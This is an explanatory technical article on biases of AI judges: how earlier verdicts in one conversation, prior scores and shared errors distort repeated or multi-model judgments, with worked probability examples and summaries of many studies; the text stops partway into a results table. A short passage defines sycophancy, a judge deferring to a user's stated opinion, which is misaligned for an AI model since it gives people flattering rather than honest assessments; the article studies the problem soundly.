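# Context Contamination When an AI Judge Is Queried Repeatedly in One Conversation

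## AI judges, conversations and repeated queries

An AI judge is a language model asked to score, compare or approve a piece of work. Suppose a software team uses one to review code changes. A developer pastes the first change into a chat and asks whether it is ready for release, and the judge says no and gives a reason. It then rejects nine more changes in the same chat. Next, someone pastes in an eleventh change, unrelated to the first ten. The judge needs only the instructions and the eleventh change to answer, but it also reads the ten rejections earlier in the chat. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, starts from this case and asks whether the judge still evaluates the eleventh change fairly.

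If the ten rejections make an eleventh more likely, even though they have no bearing on the new code, the verdict shows context contamination. An exact definition depends on what a judge produces and how it receives the conversation.

### What a judge produces

The item is the piece of work being judged, which can be an answer, an essay, a code change or any other text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample prompts for the usual judging formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one response and gives it a number, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two responses and picks the better one. The developer can also supply a reference answer for the judge to mark against. The least detailed format is a yes/no verdict, which the code review uses.

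Many judges also get a rubric, a written list of criteria with the points or levels available for each. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5, divided into six bands from "unacceptable" to "excellent", with 4.0 as the pass mark. A pass mark turns a score into a yes/no verdict, so a shift of a tenth of a point can change the verdict on a score of 3.95 but not on a score of 2.

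Kapetanovic and colleagues list the main industrial uses of AI judges: scoring model outputs for preference learning (training a model on which of two answers is better), moderating content, deciding whether a draft needs another round of revision, and arbitrating between AI agents. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) adds feedback to students, and *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) mentions work on grading nationwide school-leaving essays. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, has moved from manual grading to model graders with periodic human checks. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI has offered an "automatic review" in which a model approves or denies an agent's requests to use tools.

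### Why earlier turns matter

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives the same rule for the Claude models. To continue a conversation, the developer has to resend all of it with the new message at the end. The eleventh request in the code review therefore contains the instructions, the first ten code changes, their ten rejections and the new change.

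With newer interfaces, the developer can send only the new message, but the model still works from the full history. OpenAI can store the conversation on its own servers, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) announce a similar feature, message threads, in beta since 2 November.

Temkit writes that production systems run many items through one conversation to save tokens, the fragments of words in which providers measure and bill text. This motive seems odd, because if every request carries all the earlier items, the eleventh is roughly eleven times as long as the first, excluding instructions. OpenAI bills for all those earlier tokens even when its server stores them. A provider may charge less for cached text, but Anthropic's *Context windows* notes that this text still occupies the context window, which is all the text a model reads before it produces its next reply.

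Each message in the window has a role. The system message holds standing instructions, such as the rubric. User messages hold what a person or program sends, here the code changes, and assistant messages hold the model's replies, here the verdicts. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that software turns the list of messages into one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each turn begins and whose it is, and the model continues that sequence. An assistant message is just text after a marker, so the model need not have written it. Anthropic tells developers that they may insert synthetic assistant messages, which lets experimenters write whatever history of verdicts they like.

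To continue the sequence, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given everything before it. The software picks one, appends it, and the process repeats. If c is the context and the reply consists of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, then

P(reply | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × P(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) × …

The ten rejections are part of c in every factor. Training may have led the model to give them little weight, but the arithmetic does not set that weight to zero.

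A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature T, it raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If "yes" has probability 0.60 and "no" has 0.40 at T = 1, then "yes" rises to about 0.69 at T = 0.5, and near T = 0 the answer is practically always "yes". A low temperature can exaggerate or conceal the effect of a conversation's history. Near T = 0, a history that lowers "yes" from 0.60 to 0.45 flips the verdict nearly every time, while one that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.80 has no visible effect. Developers can't always choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any value except the default, and that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models.

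A judge has a verdict distribution for each item, meaning the probabilities of the different verdicts it would give if someone sent the same request many times. For a bare "yes" or "no", a researcher can sometimes get these from the token probabilities. Some interfaces don't report token probabilities; a user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that they are unavailable for reasoning models. When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its final "no" also depends on the reasoning it happened to write, so the verdict distribution is an average over all the reasoning it might have written. In practice, the researcher has to repeat the call and count the verdicts.

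### Five situations that are easy to confuse

The judge may see an earlier score for the item it is judging. Kapetanovic and colleagues name three ways this can happen: through a tag on a revised draft, a label from an earlier stage of a pipeline, or the result of a previous round of self-evaluation. This could cause anchoring, in which a score or label seen beforehand shifts the judgment.

In the code review, nobody has scored the eleventh change yet, but the conversation already contains verdicts on other changes. The new verdict may move towards them, which is assimilation, or away from them, which is contrast. With contrast, a judge that has just read ten terrible changes might well rate a mediocre one more favourably than it otherwise would.

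Contamination can also occur without an earlier turn, when a judge rates several criteria in one reply. The model conditions each token on those it has already written, so if it scores grammar first, that score is in the context when it scores argument. When the judgment on one criterion influences the others, this is called a halo effect. A developer can instead ask for one criterion per call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) calls these two modes whole-rubric and per-criterion judging.

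A re-query is a further request for a judgment in a conversation that already contains one. When it concerns the same item ("please check that again"), the context includes the first verdict and usually the reasons for it. For its newer models, Anthropic by default also keeps the thinking that preceded earlier replies. A second "no" that is mostly copied from the first does little to confirm it.

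Finally, the judge may have written the item itself earlier in the conversation. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the judge's own. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes the similar self-enhancement bias, where a model favours answers it generated, in its catalogue of twelve judge biases. But a model can favour its own style even in a new conversation where nothing reveals who wrote what. Experimenters can use synthetic messages to separate the two biases, by putting another writer's text into an assistant message or the model's own text into a user message.

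All of this can happen in one ordinary chat. A coding agent writes a patch, reviews it under four headings, gives it a 3, revises it, reviews it again and moves on to the next patch. If the last score looks wrong, you can't tell from the transcript alone which of these influences caused it.

### What counts as contamination

An AI judge's context holds the instructions and rubric q, the item x, and any other content h. The judge returns a verdict v. In a fresh context, which is a new conversation holding only q and x, the verdict has the distribution P(v | q, x). When the context also holds h, the distribution is P(v | q, h, x). Context contamination is a difference between these two distributions that h causes even though it carries no evidence about the item.

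The definition refers to distributions because single verdicts are misleading. Suppose a judge approves a certain code change 60% of the time in a fresh context and 50% of the time after ten rejections. If we submit the change once in each condition, the two verdicts will disagree half the time. But two *fresh* verdicts would disagree 48% of the time anyway (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so one flipped verdict is almost no evidence that the history had an effect. Ye and colleagues treat any difference between the outputs on an original prompt and an altered one as a sign of bias, which works only if the judge gives nearly the same output every time it sees the same prompt.

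The difference can be measured in several ways. Temkit subtracts the probability of a given answer in a fresh conversation from its probability after the history. Kapetanovic and colleagues compare mean scores, but a mean can miss contamination because a history that pushed every verdict towards the middle of the scale could leave the average unchanged.

"Causes" means that the shift appears when someone changes h and keeps the model, the instructions and the item the same. "No evidence" is harder to satisfy, because it means that for anyone who has the rubric and the item, knowing h would not change the right verdict. Kapetanovic and colleagues meet this condition by drawing the earlier score at random, so that it can't reflect the quality of the text. Scores in real pipelines aren't random and can be evidence. If a careful reviewer ran the code yesterday and gave it a 2, a judge that can't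 run the code should take that score into account. Kapetanovic and colleagues also note that among human raters, earlier scores can help with calibration when individual ratings are noisy. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) draws a similar line between reference information, which may help establish correctness, and social cues, which can sway a judge without being reliable evidence about the answer. In OpenAI's automatic review, the model decides partly based on the intent of the conversation, so the earlier turns are part of x.

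The ten rejections can also be evidence when the judge can't see everything that matters. If the same developer wrote all eleven changes, a poor record makes a hidden fault in the eleventh more likely, and human reviewers do look harder at code from careless colleagues. But the earlier rejections shouldn't count when the rubric covers only properties visible in the item, or in an exam, where the rules usually forbid marking one candidate by the work of another.

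### When the judge learns how to read the rubric

The definition is harder to apply when the rubric is ambiguous. *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models grade legal answers, describes a Thai bar exam in which the grading regulation did not cover a point and three examiners split over how to read it. A judge could face the same problem when marking many such answers in one chat, with a rubric that gives a point for "citing the relevant provision". Suppose the candidates in items 3 and 9 both describe the right provision but get its number wrong, and the judge awards the point in item 3. It would award the point in item 9 about half the time in a fresh context, but does so nearly always after item 3. The distribution of its verdicts on item 9 has moved a long way, and although item 3 contains no facts about candidate 9, the judge seems to have gained something useful from it.

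Whether the shift on item 9 is contamination depends on where the reading came from. If the history shows that an examiner with the authority to rule on the point confirmed the reading for item 3, that ruling bears on the right verdict for item 9, so the shift is not contamination. A careful developer would copy the ruling into the rubric. If the judge chose the reading alone, and could as easily have chosen the other on another run, its verdict on item 3 is not evidence for either reading. A developer can test for this by replaying item 9 with the verdict on item 3 reversed. If the verdict on item 9 also reverses, and nobody authorised either reading, the shift is contamination.

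Candidates 3 and 9 should still get the same mark, and lawyers take this kind of consistency seriously. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao et al., 2026) describes models of precedent in which a court that once ruled for one side must do so again whenever that side's case is no weaker than before. The legal system gives a court's decisions that authority, but an earlier verdict in a chat has none unless the developer grants it. Following earlier verdicts also keeps marks consistent only within one conversation. In another conversation, the judge may settle on the opposite reading of the rubric, and the candidates in that batch would lose a point through no fault of their own. Adding a sentence to the rubric to clarify the intended reading would help the judge treat both batches alike. Anthropic advises developers to write tasks on which two experts would independently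 reach the same verdict, and warns that vague rubrics make judgments inconsistent.

The definition therefore counts consistency that the judge creates itself as contamination, even when the outcome looks good. This is a little harsh, but it is right when a rubric is supposed to fix the standard in advance. Some systems are instead designed to retrieve similar past cases and reuse their outcomes. In those systems, the past cases are part of q, and only a shift beyond what they justify is contamination.

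### Neighbouring problems

"Contamination" already has another meaning in this field. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) uses the word, as most people do, to mean that test questions or close variants of them appear in a model's training data and inflate its results. That kind of contamination is in the model's weights, so starting a new conversation does not remove it.

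Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second in a pairwise comparison. It resembles context contamination in that the order of the answers carries no evidence about them, but it occurs even in a fresh context, where h is empty, because it comes from how the request arranges the material. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) avoids position bias between answers by scoring each response in its own prompt. Some position bias may remain even then, since *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that judges also prefer score options at certain positions in a rubric's list.

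Long conversations can also make a judge less accurate overall. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the loss of accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows. If a judge errs after fifty turns, the cause may be the length of the history rather than the verdicts in it. To separate these causes, an experiment needs a comparison history of equal length that doesn't lean towards "yes" or "no".

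Sycophancy is deference to an opinion that the user has stated, as when a student writes "I think this essay deserves an A" above the essay. Temkit excludes it from the code-review case by design because the user never gives an opinion, so any conformity would be to the judge's own earlier answers. The distinction is less clear when the user asks about the same item again, since "Are you sure?" strongly suggests an opinion without stating one. Neutral wording such as "grade this answer again" helps, though a judge might still take the request as a sign that the first grade was wrong.

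## What a second verdict from the same judge is worth

A developer who doubts a verdict will often just ask for another one. If the judge rejects the code change again, the developer feels surer that the change is bad. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The judge gave the same verdict twice.
2. A wrong verdict would be unlikely to recur.
3. So the verdict is probably right.

According to Ding (2026) in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, most systems that companies build from AI judges assume the middle step. These systems treat consistency among several judges, or among one model's samples, as a sign of correctness.

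A matching second verdict sometimes justifies more confidence in the first. Suppose a judge gets 20% of its yes/no verdicts wrong, and the second verdict errs independently of the first. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so two matching verdicts are right 94% of the time (64 out of 68), compared with 80% for a single verdict.

When a judge is queried twice in one conversation, its first verdict is part of the text from which it produces the second. In Temkit's experiments, verdicts on unchanged items moved with the earlier answers in the chat. A fresh context removes the first verdict, but the model's weights are the same, so whatever made it misread the item the first time may do so again.

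### Independent given the item, or given the right answer

Two verdicts are conditionally independent given the item if, for someone who already knows the judge's verdict distribution on that item, one verdict gives no further information about the other:

P(v₁, v₂ | q, x) = P(v₁ | q, x) × P(v₂ | q, x)

Verdicts from two fresh calls are, almost by construction, independent given q and x, because the model retains nothing between calls. If the judge is asked again in the same conversation, the second verdict is no longer independent, because it is drawn from P(v₂ | q, x, v₁), which includes the first verdict, v₁, as a condition.

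This is still not enough for the developer's argument. The developer knows at best how often the judge errs in general, not how it leans on this particular code change. The argument therefore needs errors that are independent given the right answer, and errors from fresh calls can be far from independent in that sense.

To see why, let e(x) be the probability that a fresh verdict on item x is wrong. Two fresh verdicts on x are both wrong with probability e(x)². Averaged over items with the same right answer, the chance of a double error is

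mean of e(x)² = (mean of e(x))² + variance of e(x)

The variance is zero only if the judge is equally likely to err on every item. Suppose two judges are each wrong 20% of the time. Judge A has a 20% chance of error on every item, so two verdicts on the same item are both wrong 4% of the time. Judge B is always right on four items out of five and always wrong on the fifth, so both verdicts are wrong 20% of the time, and repeating the query adds nothing to B's first verdict. One verdict per item isn't enough to tell the two judges apart.

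The correlation between two errors, ρ, is the variance of e(x) divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average error rate. It is 0 for judge A, 1 for judge B, and in between for real judges.

### The effective number of verdicts

Suppose a judge gives n verdicts, coded as numbers, each with variance σ². Every pair of verdicts has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

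Var(mean) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The mean of m independent verdicts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of verdicts, which is how many independent verdicts would be as informative as the correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten verdicts are worth 1.8 independent verdicts when ρ is 0.5 and 1.1 when ρ is 0.9. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many verdicts the developer collects. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), which applies the same formula to committees of evaluators, notes that the effective number approaches this limit quickly.

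For two matching yes/no verdicts, we can also calculate directly how likely they are to be right. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two judges with error rates p₁ and p₂ are both wrong:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

They use the identity for two models that both accept a false claim, but it holds for any pair of errors, including two by the same judge. The last column of this table applies it to a judge that is right 80% of the time.

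| Correlation ρ | Two verdicts are worth | Ten verdicts are worth | Limit | Two matching verdicts are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | none | 94% |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 3.6 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.11 | 81% |

With ρ at 0.9, the second verdict raises the developer's confidence from 80% to 81%, which is hardly worth the call.

The effective number measures how steady an average is, but a steady average can be wrong. If a judge marks every essay 100 points too low, that error is the same in every call and doesn't add to the variance. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) also warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be, so we have to count the votes to find out.

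### Three votes in one conversation

Suppose a developer takes three votes on each code change and goes with the majority, and each vote is right 80% of the time. If the votes are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. All three are wrong 0.8% of the time, so the votes are unanimous 52% of the time, and a unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time (51.2/52).

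Now the developer asks for all three votes in one conversation. Suppose votes two and three each copy the first vote half the time and are otherwise fresh judgments. Each vote is still right 80% of the time, so checking the accuracy of individual votes would not reveal the copying.

If the first vote is right, each later vote is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The majority then goes wrong only if both later votes are wrong, which has probability 0.01. If the first vote is wrong, each later vote is right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the majority recovers only if both are right, which has probability 0.16. Overall:

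P(majority right) = 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 82.4%

P(unanimous) = 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 72%

In a single conversation, the two extra votes add 2.4 percentage points of accuracy instead of 9.6. The votes are unanimous 72% of the time instead of 52%, so a team that measured quality by agreement would conclude that the single conversation had improved the judge. But unanimous verdicts are right only 90% of the time, down from 98.5%. Unanimous wrong verdicts, the mistakes a team is least likely to look for, rise from 0.8% of all items to 7.2%.

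The copying rate of one half is only an assumption to keep the arithmetic easy. A real judge might copy more or less often, or it might treat the repeated question as a sign that its first answer was wrong and revise it.

### What fresh repeats average out

Asking for each vote in a fresh context stops the judge from copying its earlier votes. Repeated votes can then average out random error, which changes from call to call, but not systematic error, which recurs.

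The amount of random error varies widely between judges and settings. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that task. These minority verdicts were unevenly spread across tasks. They made up only 4% or 6% of verdicts on the median task, depending on the judge, but over 20% on more than a quarter of the tasks. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of the minority verdicts must come from position bias rather than chance.

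Yagubyan then asked how many votes are needed for a stable verdict, and found that a majority of eleven matched the majority of all fifty with 95% probability. This helps a developer find the judge's most frequent verdict, but that verdict can be wrong. On an item the judge gets wrong more often than right, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each fresh vote has a 30% chance of being right, a majority of eleven has only about an 8% chance.

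Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, compared repeating a judge with replacing it. Four judges evaluated the answers of ten models ten times at temperature 0. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge, but averaging over hundreds of prompts to rank the models removed most of this noise. Ayyagari also listed 15 pairs of models for which there was some prior reason to expect one to win. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, confirmed 12 of these expected results in every re-run, but only 8 of those 12 held up with the other judges. A length limit cut off some of the longer answers, which may have added to the disagreement.

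*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compares the two kinds of error as shares of the variance in scores. Twelve judges each scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times, from 0 to 1,000. Differences between repeated calls accounted for 7.8% of the variance, differences in the judges' general severity for 16.7%, and their disagreements about particular essays for 14.3%. Even unlimited repeats would remove only the 7.8%, about a fifth of the variance that comes from the judges rather than the essays, so the resulting score would be more precise but still biased.

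The most lenient judge in that study scored 30 points above the human marks on average, and the harshest scored 189 points below. The human marks came from websites where students submit practice essays, so the baseline is a bit uncertain. The 219-point gap between the two judges doesn't depend on that baseline, though, and a school's choice between them could easily change a student's result.

### How alike one model's fresh verdicts are

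The most direct measurement of ρ for repeated calls to one model comes from Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They asked seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, whether a response agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged each item ten times at temperature 0.7, under three prompts. The correct verdicts came from human labels. They computed the correlation separately for correct and incorrect responses, so that the difference between the two groups could not inflate it.

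On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. With the benchmark's standard prompt, the most correlated model had an effective number of 1.116 after ten verdicts, and by the formula another ten would raise it to 1.123. Larger models' verdicts were no less correlated than those of small models. The models' own ratings of each item's difficulty explained at most 35% of the excess variance, and usually far less.

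A standard statistical method estimates a judge's error rates from repeated votes without human labels. It formalizes the developer's argument by assuming that votes are independent given the right answer and treating strong agreement as a sign of accuracy. Zhang and Martinez tried it on 42 combinations of model, prompt and data, and it underestimated the judge's total error rate (the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate) in every one, with a median shortfall of 0.31. A judge that made the same mistakes every time could look nearly faultless by this method.

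These models are small by current standards, and Zhang and Martinez switched off extended reasoning where they could. A judge that reasons at length might vary more from call to call, though one result from a much stronger model gives no sign of this. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 classify 774 transcripts eight times each to check how much a single verdict depended on chance. All eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the transcripts. A judge that is nearly always right would agree with itself this often, but so would one that is consistently wrong on some transcripts.

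Studies of question answering, where the right answers are known, show that consistent errors are common. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller ones did, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If that pattern holds for newer models, repetition becomes a weaker check as models improve, because a larger share of their remaining mistakes recur. In Ding's experiments, models answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. In one set of results, self-agreement was high (around 0.8 or more) on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those were wrong.

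### When another model makes the same mistake

Getting the second verdict from a different model removes the errors that are specific to one model, but models from different companies share many errors.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had answered the items behind Jev's 84 most confident errors on rating tasks. Of the models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50.3%, which is how often each model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. For a second classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

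Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Of the 84 items, 72 had been rated by several people, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those. Confident errors are also an extreme sample. Across all of Jev's errors on these tasks, the models repeated its answer 9 to 34 percentage points more often than independence would predict, compared with 46 points for the confident errors.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how this affects a majority vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled. If the judges had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.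 The accuracy figures are low because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, but the 94% prediction already allows for differences in difficulty.

Hossain and colleagues tested stronger judges on pairs of answers with a known preference. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right over 90% of the time, yet all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The table lists their results with the others. The tasks differ, so only large differences between rows are informative.

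| Study | Verdicts | Mean correlation of errors | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | Ten fresh calls to one model | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT, Claude and Grok, one verdict each | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The low correlation among the open-weight judges is less impressive than it looks, because they were right only about 63% of the time. Weak judges make many careless errors that other judges don't share. Stronger judges have mostly eliminated those, and the cases they still get wrong are hard for all of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency across more than 350 models: the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided. On one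 set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give a third. Some of this agreement is probably due to wrong options that would tempt anyone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the same measure was 87% on questions about Colombian law, and that a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%).

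Forecasting gives a rough comparison between models and people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Surprising events raise such correlations among both models and people, because every forecaster gets them wrong.

A different model can still be worth asking. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which one Qwen model repeated the same error every time, and found that a larger Llama model did so on only 9.6% of them. In content moderation, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that a majority of three models caught more violations than single models and raised fewer false alarms. So a second model will catch some errors that a repeat would miss, though the gain depends on how good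 it is as well as how different. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five open-weight ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, less than the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok scored by themselves.

Counting matching verdicts cannot show how many errors the judges share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that judges' scores and disagreements cannot reveal a common error without an outside reference or an assumption about the error's structure. The usual reference is a set of items with trusted human labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) likewise concludes that answering questions about the judge itself requires either such labels or varied phrasings of the instruction.

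Gorbett and colleagues found a way to get part of the answer from logic alone. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models accept both, they share an error. Up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this check could certify at least 11% as false without any labels. A developer could run a similar check on a single judge by asking in one fresh context whether the code change is ready for release and in another whether it needs more work. Two yeses would reveal a mistake that asking the same question twice might not. But the check would miss the error if the judge misread the code in the same way both times, because it would answer yes to one question and no to the other, as a correct judge would.

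## An earlier score shown to the judge

Verdicts from fresh contexts can share errors, but a judge that can see an earlier score has another reason to repeat it.

Psychologists call the equivalent effect in people anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune numbered 0 to 100 in front of people. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number spun, and then asked people to estimate it. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

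A common measure of anchoring divides the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors. The measure is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if their estimates move as far as the anchors do. For the wheel, it is 20/55, or 0.36. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual range in human experiments.

In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people start from the number they have and adjust too little. That number can also come from their own unfinished calculation. Students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1, which equals 40,320, gave a median estimate of 2,250, while others who saw the same product in ascending order gave a median of 512.

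The people in the wheel experiment watched the number come up by chance, so they had good reason to ignore it. An AI judge that reads "Prior score: 2.0" usually can't tell whether a careful expert or a random number generator produced it.

### When an earlier score is evidence

Take a judge that puts the chance that a code change is ready for release at 80%, and then learns that an earlier reviewer rejected it. If the reviewer is right with probability r, and errs independently of the judge, Bayes' rule gives

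new odds = old odds × (1 − r)/r

The judge's original 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. A rejection from a reviewer who is right 70% of the time should lower it to 63%, and one from a reviewer who is right 90% of the time should lower it to 31%. A rejection decided by a coin toss should not change it. If the reviewer is the same model as the judge, its rejection should count for less than one from an independent reviewer with the same r, because the two share errors.

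*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) uses a more general version of this rule as a benchmark for how models combine their own answers with outside suggestions. A rational model would multiply its full prior odds by the strength of the evidence. On arithmetic problems, the tested models instead raised their prior odds to a power between 0.20 and 0.65, discounting what they already believed. With a power of 0.4, the judge's odds of 4 to 1 would shrink to 1.7 to 1 before it considered the rejection. A rejection from the reviewer who is right 70% of the time would then lower the judge's confidence in the change to 43%, and the judge would reject a change that it should still have approved.

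For numerical scores, a formula from test theory does the same job. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) applies it to financial advice, where an adviser knows some facts about a client and also has the client's own answer to a question about risk. The answer is noisy, so the adviser's estimate should move only part of the way towards it. In the simplest case that part is

λ = (ρ − R²)/(1 − R²)

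Here ρ is the reliability of the answers, the share of their variance that is not noise, and R² is the share that the known facts explain. With the study's values of 0.47 and 0.21, λ is 0.33. For an AI judge, the earlier score takes the place of the answer and the text takes the place of the facts. If earlier scores have a reliability of 0.6 and the text explains 0.5 of their variance, λ is 0.2, and an earlier score two points lower than the text suggests should lower the judgment by 0.4 points. λ is zero when the text explains everything reliable in the earlier score, as it does when the rubric covers only what the judge can see.

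Current models seem to give noisy answers far more weight than the formula would allow. The study tested how strongly seven models from late 2026 reacted to an investor's answer, with and without being told that it was highly reliable. Without being told, five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, reacted 96% to 100% as strongly as they did when told. The figure was 89% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, while the formula would allow 33%. An investor's answer differs from a reviewer's score, but both are noisy numbers that a model could take at face value.

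Small models follow hints even when the source's stated accuracy gives no reason to. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju et al., 2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as the opinion of a professor, a friend or the user's dog. The professor's hint had the strongest effect, and the dog's was about as persuasive as the friend's. Another test stated how often the source was right. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, and an answer from a source that is never right must be wrong. Small Qwen and Gemma models moved towards the hinted answer in both cases. They moved away from it when the hint said that the answer was *not* X, so they could use negative information when the prompt stated it directly.

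Showing the judge a good earlier score can improve its accuracy. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, had three open-weight models rate 98 health research papers from 1 to 4. In some runs, the prompt included the rounded average score of the specialist human reviewers. Accuracy rose in all seven settings they compared, for example from 64% to 84% for the largest Llama model. However, the same human scores served as the answer key, so any tendency to follow the supplied score would have raised accuracy.

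Preiss and Yang also tried every guide score from 1 to 4 on each paper, and the model's score matched the guide in 31.89% of cases. A model that ignored the guide would match it 25% of the time, since one of the four guides always equals its own score. So the models copied the guide only a little. In the main analysis, even when the guide was the correct score, it fixed fewer than half of their mistakes.

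The written reviews changed along with the scores. When a correct guide score raised a rating that had been too low, the review usually became more positive. Correct guide scores worked less well when the rating had been too high. Even where the score came down to the right level, the reviews missed most of the experts' reasons for it, covering only about 24% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had named, against 20% where the score stayed too high.

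### Random scores shown to eight judges

Kapetanovic and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on AI judges. They used GPT-5.2 to write 20 decent but not outstanding answers, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight other models then scored them from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark.

Each judge scored every answer under three prompts, with the text of the answer unchanged. The first prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. The second added a note that the answer was a revision. The third kept that note and added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. They kept this score below the pass mark because a draft that had passed would not normally come back for revision. They ran each combination of judge, answer and prompt 100 times at each of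 four temperature settings, making 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 gave a usable score.

The table shows how the scores and the share of passing answers changed between the plain prompt and the one with the prior score.

| Judge | Mean change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
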